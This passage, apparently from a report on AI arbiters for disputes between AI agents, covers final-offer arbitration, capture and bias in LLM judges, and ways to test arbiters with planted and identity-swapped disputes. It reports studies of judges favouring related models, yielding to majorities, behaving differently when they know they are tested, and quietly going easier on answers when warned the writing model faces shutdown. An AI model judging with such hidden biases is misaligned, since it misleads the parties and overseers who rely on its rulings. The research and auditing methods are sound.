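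Letting the parties comment on the summaries is a safeguard that ADRP and Internet Court could copy. If the arbiter had misread the logo brief, the parties could correct a page of text before the ruling instead of paying for an appeal afterwards. The human review is valuable only if the reviewer reads carefully, which Anthropic's testers often failed to do.

In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, says US courts might not enforce a ruling that no human has approved. In April, Stone claimed that his arbitration mandate complied with the main US arbitration law, which dates from 1925, and would make the protocol enforceable without new legislation. But the September version forbids users of the protocol to promise that a court will enforce it.

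Escrow reduces the need for a court because the program that holds the money can pay the winner directly. If the winner is owed more than the escrow contains, it cannot cover the rest.

### Making the arbiter choose one side's offer

A panel that can split the $800 in any proportion has wide discretion. If it tends to settle in the middle, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, as they did with the mediator that proposed a halfway price for processor time.

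In *final-offer arbitration*, each side names a figure and the arbiter must choose one of them. Major League Baseball uses this method for some players' salaries. An extreme demand is risky because it makes the other side's figure look more reasonable. The offers still do not converge, however, and one can calculate how far apart they should be.

Suppose the arbiter privately decides on a fair payment, x, and chooses whichever offer is closer. The parties do not know x, but they agree about how likely each value is. Let the shop offer b and the designer demand s, with s the larger. The arbiter chooses the shop's offer if x is below the midpoint, m:

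m = (b + s) / 2

Let F(m) be the probability that x is below m. The expected payment is:

b × F(m) + s × (1 − F(m))

The designer wants to make this as large as possible. If it raises its demand by $1, it gains $1 whenever it wins, but the midpoint rises by 50 cents, which makes winning less likely. Let f(m) be the *probability density* at m, which is how fast F rises there. The designer has no reason to change its demand when the gain equals the loss:

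1 − F(m) = (s − b) × f(m) / 2

The shop wants to make the payment as small as possible, and the same reasoning gives:

F(m) = (s − b) × f(m) / 2

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(m) must equal 1 − F(m), which makes both of them one half. Each side therefore has an even chance of winning, and the gap between the offers is:

s − b = 1 / f(m)

If x follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ, the density at its centre is 1/(σ√(2π)). The gap is then:

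s − b = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

In the logo dispute, suppose the parties expect the arbiter's figure to average $400, with a standard deviation of $100. The shop should offer about $275 and the designer should ask for about $525. If the standard deviation were $200, the offers would be about $149 and $651. The method therefore brings the offers close together only when the parties can predict the arbiter's figure fairly well.

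AI arbiters may be unusually predictable. If the parties know which model will judge, they can run it on the case a hundred times beforehand. If this reduced the standard deviation to $10, the offers would be only about $25 apart, and the parties would have little reason not to settle. But the same trial runs could also help them find wording that sways the model, so the offers could converge on a figure that reflects its weaknesses rather than the quality of the logo. Choosing the model at random would make such wording harder to find, but it would also widen the gap between the offers.

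Final-offer arbitration might encourage settlement by making a ruling riskier. If the arbiter awarded its own figure, the result would have a standard deviation of $100. With final offers, the payment is always about $125 above or below the average. A cautious business would concede more in a settlement to avoid that risk. A principal with thousands of small disputes has less reason to do so, because its wins and losses even out, and the risk would not affect the decisions of an agent instructed to maximise average profit.

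The method also does little about overconfidence. If the designer expects the arbiter's figure to average $500 and the shop expects $300, each will think the other's proposals are unfair under either system. A platform could test which system leads to more settlements by randomly assigning small disputes to one or the other.

Internet Court could host this kind of arbitration even though its verdicts are all-or-nothing. The shop would pay the designer the undisputed $275 and put only the remaining $250 into escrow. The jury would judge a claim such as "a fair price for this logo is closer to $525 than to $275". The parties would also have to replace the rule about undetermined results, perhaps by requiring the jury to choose.

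The drawback is that the arbiter must choose one of the offers even when both are bad. If the offers are $275 and $525, it cannot award $400, even when it knows that amount is fair. The problem is worse when each offer covers several matters, such as price, delivery and who owns the design. The designer could attach an unreasonable ownership clause to an attractive price, and the arbiter would have to accept both or neither. Choosing an offer on each matter separately avoids this, but it gives the arbiter back some of the discretion the method was supposed to remove.

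### When a rule meets facts nobody foresaw

Stock exchanges have used both judgement and fixed limits. After the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US exchanges cancelled many trades made at extreme prices, using a cut-off they chose after the trades had taken place. Later rules set limits in advance.

A cut-off chosen after the event is hard to defend, even if the people who choose it are honest. Suppose a stock normally trades at $40 and two traders buy it during a crash, one at $19 and the other at $21. If the exchange cancels trades more than 50% below the normal price, only the first trader loses the bargain. A cut-off of 45% would cancel both trades, and a cut-off of 55% would cancel neither. Anyone choosing the figure at that point can work out who will gain from it. A limit announced in advance may be just as arbitrary, but the exchange could not have chosen it to suit a particular trader,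 and traders can take it into account before they buy.

Rules are also cheap to apply. Suppose a fixed rule decides 4% of disputes wrongly, while a person decides 2% wrongly and costs $10 per case. In an $800 dispute, the rule's extra errors send an average of $16 to the wrong party (2% of $800), so the person is worth paying. In a $100 dispute, that average is only $2, so the rule is the better choice, and the two break even at $500. This is a good argument for limits like Stone's, which send small disputes to automatic judges and large ones to people, although the right dividing line depends on error rates that nobody has yet measured for his protocol.

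The averages leave out an important difference in where the errors fall. A person's mistakes may be scattered across many kinds of case. A rule fails wherever the facts differ from what its author had in mind, and it fails the same way every time, so an agent that finds such a case can exploit it repeatedly.

In an example from Forbes Hrvatska, a shop receives a logo that looks excellent, but an image search suggests that the designer's agent took it from someone else's portfolio. If the acceptance criteria covered only the file format, colours and deadline, the logo would pass, and an arbiter limited to those criteria would have to pay for it. The shop could then add a test for originality, but that would not help with the logo it had already received.

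For cases like this, Stone allows a claim that the work met the criteria but was "unfit for principal's purpose", and arbiters decide it. However, he also has code settle the dispute automatically if the work passes every check. The two rules conflict in the case of the copied logo. The first should prevail, because the claim would otherwise be useless.

Stone's own worked example also depends on judgement. A business asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland without naming the state, and the agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The order contains no acceptance criteria. The panel returns $175 to the business and gives the hotel $75. The business would have lost the full $250 under a rule that ambiguity counts against whoever wrote the order, and the hotel, which had supplied exactly the room the agent asked for, would have received nothing under a rule that a booking in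 the wrong city means a full refund.

That result seems fair, but the protocol gives no basis for choosing 70/30 over 60/40. The next panel might choose a different split for the same mistake, and neither side could have predicted it. Stone proposes that panels look up past rulings on similar orders and either follow them or explain why the new case is different. After a few such cases, hotels and travellers would have a fairly good idea of how a panel would split the cost of a vague booking.

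The remedy needs records that people can search and read. Stone postpones the search tools to a later version of the protocol. Each ruling contains only a hash of the panel's reasons, so someone has to store the full text separately. The sample code in the September version lets a panel leave the reasons blank. Later panels can also spread a mistake by copying a bad ruling without examining it.

The parties could give an arbiter limited discretion by letting it depart from a rule only if it names the fact the rule did not anticipate, and by capping the amount it may move in such a case. For the copied logo, the panel might hold the $800 and pass the case to a person instead of ordering a refund. Someone with authority over the rules should then decide whether to change them for later orders. A rule is probably wrong if panels keep departing from it for the same reason, but if they give a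 different reason each time, they may simply dislike the results.

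## How familiarity with the agents biases an arbiter

An arbiter with some discretion can use it to favour the same party repeatedly. *Capture* is a lasting bias in an arbiter's rulings towards parties it knows, resembles or depends on.

Several things could bias the arbiter toward the designer in the logo dispute. The arbiter might run on the same model as the designer's agent, or have been trained on the same data (resemblance). It might have ruled on the designer's earlier orders (repeated contact). Other agents might all argue for the designer (social pressure), or the marketplace where the designer sells might choose and pay the arbiter (dependence). These causes need different remedies. For example, a model from another company would resemble the designer's agent less, but it would be just as dependent if the marketplace still paid for it.

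### Judges that resemble a party

Early studies found that language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. This preference may be sound judgment rather than bias, because a good model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better.

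In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies to test another explanation for why judges choose their own answers. A judge that cannot answer a question may also fail to recognise a better answer, and would then often choose its own by chance. The researchers looked only at cases where the judge's answer was wrong or worse than its rival's. They replaced that answer with an equally poor one from a different model, had the judge choose again, and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

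On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, only 23.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after accounting for how often judges chose other models' inferior answers, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. Some of the larger Qwen 2.5 models still favoured themselves on several tasks.

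Most of those judges were old by 2026. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove differences in writing style, the researchers had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 instead of writing a story. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

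In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labeled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. An arbiter may therefore be fair to an agent that runs on its own model until something in the file identifies the model.

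Real disputes contain plenty of text, however, and style may reveal a relationship that no label mentions. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four model families on answers from different models in the same families. They collected 9,312 judgements and compared the support that each family's answers received from its own judge with the support they received from the other three:

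| Answers from | Support from own family's judge | Support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |

The average advantage was 6.7 percentage points. Because each row compares different judges of the same answers, the quality of the answers cannot explain the gap. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human ratings of a smaller set of answers.

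Familiar wording probably explains part of the advantage. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. The judges were older models and not very reliable. They changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, so a party might gain more from the order of the answers than from having a related judge.

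The results of Awuni and colleagues and of Roytburg and colleagues are closer than they first appear. If a judge chose its own inferior answers 40% of the time and only 10.4% of those choices reflected real self-preference, the bias would be about 4 points, which is within Awuni and colleagues' range of 3.4 to 8.4. A bias of that size would rarely change the outcome of a one-sided case, but it could decide a close one, and an arbiter sees many close cases because parties tend to settle the obvious ones.

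*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found the same pattern in a setting closer to an arbiter's work. Four models judged simulated conversations between customers with complaints and the agents handling them. Relative to the other judges' scores for the same conversations, each judge favoured agents from its own model family most.

### Relationships hidden in the training data

An agent can also resemble an arbiter because it learned from the arbiter's model. Developers often train small, cheap models on answers written by a larger one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these "students" against one another.

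Their score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher exceeds its average with both judges in the pair. For example, if the average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that the student wins 61.8% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38.2% when the other model does. With Mistral 7B as the student, that was the score for GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers:

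| Relationship to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Another series from the same family | 2.8% |

For GPT-4o and LLaMA, though, the score was close to zero. The two models may have similar preferences, in which case each could also favor an agent that learned from the other. The score can't detect this because it measures only the difference between two judges.

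Asking the arbiter whether it recognises a party would not solve the problem, because the large models identified their own students only about as often as chance. A small program trained for the task, however, identified a student's teacher from among the three 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the bias between GPT-4o and a newer version of Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. In another test, which used human judgements as the standard, paraphrasing did not help, but adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced its excess errors from 17.8 points to 7.3.

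In a dispute, two agents sold under different names may therefore have very different relationships to the same arbiter. The parties may be unable to find this out, because most developers do not disclose their training data.

### What the arbiter remembers from earlier cases

Human arbitrators can't choose to forget parties they have dealt with before, but most language models start each case with no memory of earlier ones unless someone gives them notes, past rulings or a reputation score. The arbiter's designer therefore largely controls how much repeated contact can affect it.

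Even a single previous score can affect a judge's scoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark. Since the text never changed, that score should have made no difference.

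Seeing a low earlier score reduced the average score for seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed. For GPT-4.1, which was examined more closely, the presence of a low score mattered much more than how low it was. A warning to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the effect in the case the researchers tested.

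An appeal panel that sees the first ruling could be influenced in the same way. The experiment shows that earlier judgements influence later ones, but not that an arbiter becomes lenient towards a party it knows, because the earlier scores were all low and were for the same text.

Past rulings on other cases have a more complicated effect. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the outcomes and the facts of earlier cases separately. It found that earlier approvals made a new approval more likely, but strong facts in earlier cases made a new case look weaker. If a designer has won many disputes with excellent logos, its record of wins may therefore help in the next dispute, but an ordinary logo may look poor compared with its earlier ones. The paper also describes work by Temkit, who found that earlier turns in a conversation influenced later judgements by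 12 models, mostly on questions where the model was uncertain.

No study has directly tested how long service affects a model arbiter. A good test would have one arbiter rule on the same agents for months, keeping its notes, and periodically give the same disputes to a fresh copy without the notes. If the experienced copy ruled for familiar agents more often, researchers would then need to find out whether its notes contained useful facts or only a good opinion of those agents. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that long service biases model arbiters toward the agents they judge rests on analogy with people and on short experiments with scores and past cases.

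### Pressure from a majority or an authority

An arbiter can also favour a party it has never encountered if enough other agents support that party. In the overheating-phone debate, Huang and colleagues gave the moderator an initial preference and varied which side had seven agents and which had three. The engineers' proposal to repair the software was always correct.

When the moderator initially favoured slowing the processor but faced seven engineers, it switched in three of four runs. When it initially favoured the repair but faced seven analysts, it switched in all four, abandoning the right answer for the wrong one. It never switched when the seven engineers agreed with its initial preference.

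Four runs per condition are too few to show whether wrong majorities are as persuasive as correct ones. The moderator may have been reasonable to change sides, since its first view came from its prompt and the agents then gave it arguments. But the analysts all relied on the same kind of evidence, customer reviews, so seven of them agreeing was little better evidence than one analyst's view. A useful comparison would have given the moderator each side's case once, without revealing how many agents supported it.

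Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in a news experiment. Seven agents searched popular sources that carried a false story, while three checked specialist sources that contradicted it. After five rounds, the agent that summarised their findings declared the story true in six of ten runs.

A claim of authority had an even stronger effect. In another experiment, five agents worked in sequence on a treatment plan. The second recommended the plan that followed medical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended a worse one. The fourth checked for problems such as allergies and wrong doses, and the fifth made the final choice. When the prompts for the last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced, the group chose the worse plan in all ten runs, even though the prompts also included a warning that authorities can be wrong. Without that description,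 the group chose the plan that followed the guidelines in all ten runs.

A judge that checks the facts for itself may still be biased. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database and confirmed that another agent had moved all 200 records correctly. One judge had also received a false assessment, supposedly from an expert. That judge scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

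Models differ widely in how easily other models sway them. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models speak in turn about moral dilemmas. Verdicts given earlier in the same round influenced later ones with an odds ratio of 9.20 for GPT, 5.21 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. An odds ratio of 9.20 would raise an even chance of giving a particular verdict to about 90%, while 1.03 would leave it almost unchanged.

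No simple correction would suit every model. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that Mistral 7B rated an answer higher when it also saw correct answers from other models, while GPT-4o and several others rated it lower. Telling an arbiter to resist the majority could also backfire. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups of agents gained when members followed a majority with a better answer and lost when they followed one with a worse answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues in which a language-model arbiter read whole debates and decided when to overrule the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, compared with 81.2% for a more cautious program trained for the task.

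### Who chooses and pays the arbiter

The best-known theory of capture comes from the study of government regulators and concerns dependence. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them, for example by keeping out new competitors. An industry can offer politicians votes and money in return.

Consumers may lose more in total than the industry gains, but they find it harder to organise. Suppose a rule transfers $10 million from a million customers to ten companies. Each company gains $1 million and can afford to send lawyers to every hearing. Each customer loses $10, which is too little to justify the time it would take to read the rule.

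Critics pointed out that the theory is incomplete, since governments have also imposed rules that industries opposed, and the United States removed protections from its airlines and trucking companies. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) extended the theory by having politicians balance an industry's support against that of consumers, so neither group gets everything it wants. Capture is also hard to prove, since a regulator may often agree with an industry because the industry is often right.

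A marketplace for agents has the same imbalance. Under Stone's draft protocol, the arbiters earn $16 from an $800 dispute. A company that receives 1,000 such disputes a month from the marketplace would lose $16,000 a month if it lost that contract, but only $16 if it lost the clothing shop's business. The rulings could favor the marketplace's sellers even if the model making them had no information about this money, because the marketplace could test ten models on old disputes and choose the one that most often ruled for its sellers.

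Arbitration between people provides some evidence of this problem. In *Employment Arbitration* (1997), Lisa Bingham found that employees did worse against employers that used arbitration repeatedly than against those that used it once. The arbitrators may have hoped for more work from the repeat employers. But repeat employers may also have better lawyers and records, and may settle the cases they expect to lose.

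Settlement alone can create a large gap in win rates. Suppose two employers each face 100 claims, of which 50 are justified, and the arbitrator never makes a mistake. The first employer settles nothing, so employees win 50% of the rulings. The second settles 40 of the justified claims, so the arbitrator rules on 10 justified and 50 unjustified claims, and employees win only 17%. A difference in win rates therefore cannot prove capture unless the cases are comparable.

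In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), Egan, Matvos and Seru studied how arbitrators are chosen for disputes between US brokerage firms and their customers. Both sides could reject names from a randomly generated list, but the firms knew more about the arbitrators. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were more likely to be chosen.

Giving both sides an equal right to reject arbitrators may not be fair if only one side knows the arbitrators' records. Suppose a list has five arbitrators who lean towards firms and five who lean towards customers, and each side can reject four. The firm rejects four of the customer-friendly ones. The customer doesn't know the records and so rejects four of the remaining six at random, and a random draw picks one of the last two. The chance of a firm-friendly arbitrator is 5 in 6, or 83%. If the customer also knew the records, it would be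 50%. Arbitrators who want work therefore have a reason to lean towards the side that reads the records.

An AI company that supplies both the arbiter and one of the agents could have a further interest in the result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, noted that nobody had tested whether an AI judge's verdicts on integrity depended on its vendor when that vendor had also built some of the agents. It set out to examine this by having a second judge regrade a sample. If a judge did favour its vendor's agents, the cause might be its resemblance to them rather than the vendor's financial interest. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the model the same and changing only who selects and pays for it.

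### What a familiar arbiter knows

Replacing an arbiter whenever it gets to know the parties would also throw away useful knowledge. In the logo dispute, an experienced arbiter might know that this designer always sends a rough sketch before the finished file. A new one might mistake the sketch for the final work and order a refund.

Company auditors face the same trade-off, since the companies they audit pay them. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found that financial reports were of lower quality in an auditor's first few years with a company than later, with no sign of a decline in long relationships. New auditors may miss errors because they do not yet understand the business. Companies that change auditors may also be in more trouble than others, which would make their reports look worse in the early years whoever did the audit.

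However, *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that individual partners in charge of audits in Australia were less likely to warn that a client might not survive if they had served that client for a long time. The two findings are compatible, because a new partner can draw on the firm's files and experience without sharing the old partner's loyalty to the client.

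Selected parts of a model arbiter's memory are much easier to delete than parts of a person's. Whoever builds the arbiter could keep the note about sketches and delete the designer's name and record of wins. This would not remove all bias, because an unusual habit can identify a party as surely as a name. It also would not change the arbiter's resemblance to an agent or its dependence on a marketplace.

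### Telling earned trust from capture

An arbiter may have good reason to treat a party with a strong record differently. Suppose independent checks show that 5% of the designer's logos fail the brief, compared with 20% for newcomers. A reviewer then reports a fault in a logo, and such a report is nine times as likely if the logo really fails as if it does not. The arbiter can multiply the odds of failure by nine:

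Designer: (5 / 95) × 9 ≈ 0.47, or a 32% chance of failure

Newcomer: (20 / 80) × 9 = 2.25, or a 69% chance of failure

If a refund requires more than a 50% chance, the established designer keeps the money and the newcomer has to return it, even though the evidence about the logo is the same. This difference can reflect earned trust, because it comes from a record that any designer could build up. The parties may still decide that each order should be judged on its own evidence, since otherwise a newcomer is judged partly by other newcomers' mistakes.

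To distinguish this from capture, one can change the party's identity and check whether the rulings still follow the evidence. If the arbiter sees the newcomer's name with the designer's record and the same report, it should now rule for the newcomer. If it still orders a refund, it was responding to the name. Changing the name and the record together would not distinguish the two, because a fair arbiter allowed to consider records might also change its ruling.

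Strong evidence should also outweigh an arbiter's trust in an agent. If the reviewer's report were 50 times as likely for a failed logo as for an acceptable one, the chance of failure would be about 72% for the designer and 93% for the newcomer, so the arbiter should rule against either one. An arbiter that still ruled for the designer because of its record would be ignoring the evidence.

The record has to come from a source other than the arbiter's own rulings. If the designer fails 20% of the time, like the other agents, but the arbiter overlooks three out of four of those failures, the designer's record will show a 5% failure rate, and the arbiter's trust in the designer will seem to have been justified.

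## Testing an arbiter and guarding against capture

To catch an arbiter that overlooks a designer's failures, a tester needs either disputes with known right answers or pairs of disputes that should get the same ruling, whatever the right answer is.

### Planting disputes with known answers

A platform can test an arbiter by mixing invented disputes in with real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has tested its analysts this way since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepares the cases, using invented names, real street addresses and police case numbers. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 samples, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

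Planted disputes need to be disguised because an arbiter may perform differently when it knows it is being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false matches and missed more true ones on disguised samples than on samples they knew to be tests. Round sums or tidy timestamps might give a planted dispute away, so the tester should check whether another copy of the arbiter's model can tell the planted files from real ones. Planted disputes also have to stay out of real agents' records, much as Houston's laboratory keeps its invented DNA profiles out of the national database.

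Suppose a platform plants 300 disputes over two months. The arbiter should step in on 100 of them, and the other 200 are harmless.

| Measure | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Stayed out of 12 of the 100 that needed it | 12% |
| Needless interventions | Stepped into 10 of the 200 harmless ones | 5% |
| Wrong rulings | 11 of the 88 it rightly took up | 12.5% |
| No ruling | 8 of the 88 it rightly took up | 9% |

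A single score would hide most of this. The arbiter handled 259 of the 300 disputes correctly, or 86%, but an arbiter that never acted would score 67%, and it would score 95% if only 5% of the planted disputes needed a ruling.

Testers can easily leave out harmless disputes because they naturally think of wrongdoing to plant. Houston's laboratory included 89 alcohol-free samples among the 317 blood samples it planted, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks on AI agents but also raised the alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. Its own test scenarios come in pairs. In both scenarios, shared data changes while an agent is working, but the change makes the agent's action wrong in only one of them. An arbiter that stepped in at every change would catch all the harmful cases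 but fail all the harmless ones.

Some planted disputes should also involve flawed work that passes every ordinary check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes coding tasks in which a program departs from its documentation but passes the existing tests. The equivalent in the logo dispute is a copied design that meets the format and colour criteria.

Non-rulings need their own row in the table because they can hide a bias. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 invented cases in which Houston's examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they reached no conclusion in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer. The rate was 74% for items from different guns and only 31% for items from the same gun. The laboratory accepted these results because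 some of the evidence was deliberately poor. In Internet Court, where party A gets the money if the jury cannot decide, the same pattern could heavily favour A even if the jury never gave a wrong verdict.

Finding no errors in a small test is also weak evidence. Examiners who made mistakes in 5.7% of cases would still have a one in 20 chance of getting through 51 cases without a mistake. With 300 cases, an error rate of 1% would have the same chance of going unnoticed.

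Testing an arbiter on old disputes takes less work than inventing new ones, but the original rulings may be wrong. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compared language models' verdicts with the votes that had settled 259 disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. A model could score well on such a test by repeating the voters' mistakes.

### Replaying cases with the identities exchanged

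A replay test can show whether familiarity with an agent affects an arbiter's rulings, even if the tester doesn't know who should have won. The tester takes 200 past disputes, each between an agent the arbiter knows well and one it has never encountered, and has the arbiter judge each dispute twice. The second version swaps the agents' names but keeps the evidence the same. The arbiter starts from the same notes both times, but it must not see the two versions together. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which altered details such as gender in court documents, used a separate query for each version so that the model couldn't compare them.

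If the arbiter follows the evidence, the same side, such as the buyer, should win both times. Suppose that happens in 170 disputes. In the other 30, the ruling changes sides, so the same name wins twice. The familiar name wins twice in 22 of these disputes and the unfamiliar one in 8.

If names made no difference, either name would be equally likely to win each of those 30 disputes, and the familiar name would win 22 or more of them about 0.8% of the time. Including equally uneven splits in favor of the other name doubles this to 1.6%, so chance is a poor explanation. Across all 200 disputes, a side won 53.5% of the time under the familiar name and 46.5% under the other, an estimated advantage of 7 percentage points. With only 200 disputes, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

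The obvious alternative is to compare the familiar agent's win rate in one group of disputes with other agents' win rate in another. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 50%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs this many disputes:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

That makes 770 disputes in total. A replay test in which 15% of rulings change would need only about 115 disputes, each judged twice, to detect a gap of the same size. Even with 770 disputes, the tester could not rule out that the familiar agent had better cases.

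Some rulings will change even when nothing relevant to the case has changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room decisions, warns that models can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) estimated this noise at about 5% by changing only punctuation or a single word in 300 pairs of cases. They then tested 11 models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Swapping names and other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions, while changing the prestige of a source changed 5.8%. Among investment decisions, changing the source's prestige altered 22.6%.

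Three of those models changed fewer than 1.5% of their decisions in all the tests combined, so a 5% noise level can't be right for every model. The tester should measure the arbiter's own noise level by running some files through it twice unchanged. Noise should split about evenly between the two names, so it makes a real bias harder to see but does not create a false one. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. Thirty changes that split 15 to 15 would suggest that the arbiter is erratic rather than biased.

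The sample has to include disputes that the familiar agent lost, or the test can show a bias that doesn't exist. If the tester replays only disputes the agent won, every changed ruling will count as favouring it, because a change means the familiar name has won again.

The effects of names, order and writing style on an arbiter's verdict need separate tests. If swapping the parties' names leaves the verdict unchanged but swapping their writing styles changes it, the arbiter is responding to the writing. A model unrelated to either party or to the arbiter can swap the styles by rewriting each side's statement in the other side's style. To test for order effects, Mahbub and Feng (2025) asked each judge twice with the answers in opposite positions and discarded any verdict that changed (*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*). An arbiter cannot discard a dispute, but it can escalate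 one if its verdict changes with the order.

A replay can also reveal whether an arbiter's ruling is affected by what will happen to a party. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe in *Context Over Content*. They added a sentence to the prompt warning that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote the answers, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. On borderline harmful answers from one benchmark, every judge flagged fewer as unsafe under every warning, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came from a version of DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search of that model's reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgements, so a reviewer who read only an arbiter's written reasons could miss this kind of bias.

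An arbiter cannot ignore consequences altogether, because the right standard of proof depends on the remedy. But it could decide what happened before learning which remedies are possible.

### Tracking rulings over time

A replay tests an arbiter only on the day it is run. Between tests, the platform can record the parties to each ruling, how many times the arbiter has judged them before, which version of the model ruled, and who won. An unusual pattern is a reason to run a replay, but it isn't proof of bias. As the example of the two employers showed, a party that settles its weak cases will win more of the rest even if the arbiter is fair.

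Equal win rates do not show that the arbiter is unbiased either. If a familiar agent deserved to win 40% of its disputes and a newcomer deserved to win 50%, but both won 50%, the familiar agent was getting help. Equal error rates can also hide bias, as *LLMs on Trial* points out when it distinguishes bias from unequal inaccuracy. An arbiter might get 10% of each agent's disputes wrong, with all the mistakes in the familiar agent's disputes helping it and all those in the newcomer's hurting it.

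Bias toward long-standing parties is especially hard to measure. Suppose half of the designers on a marketplace deserve to win 70% of their disputes and the other half 40%, for an average of 55%. If the weaker half leave within a year, the average will rise to 70%, and the arbiter will appear to favor long-standing designers even if it doesn't. Tracking the same designers throughout avoids this problem, though their win rate may also rise because they have improved. As a check, a fresh copy of the arbiter without its notes can judge the same disputes.

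Planted disputes offer another check if the invented agents stay around long enough to become familiar. Houston's laboratory did something similar when it registered five sets of staff fingerprints in a local database under false names, so that examiners could find them in later cases. A platform could have a few invented designers take orders for months, then plant identical disputes under their names and under unfamiliar names.

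Repeated checks produce false alarms here too. If the platform tests 30 agents every month at the 5% level, it should expect 18 false alarms a year even if the arbiter is fair. Basu and Chakraborty ran 330 tests, so they adjusted their results to account for false alarms.

### Random assignment and separate pay

Random assignment prevents a party from choosing an arbiter that favours it. It also gives all arbiters a similar mix of disputes over time, so comparing win rates will reveal any arbiter that rules for a certain designer far more often than the others do.

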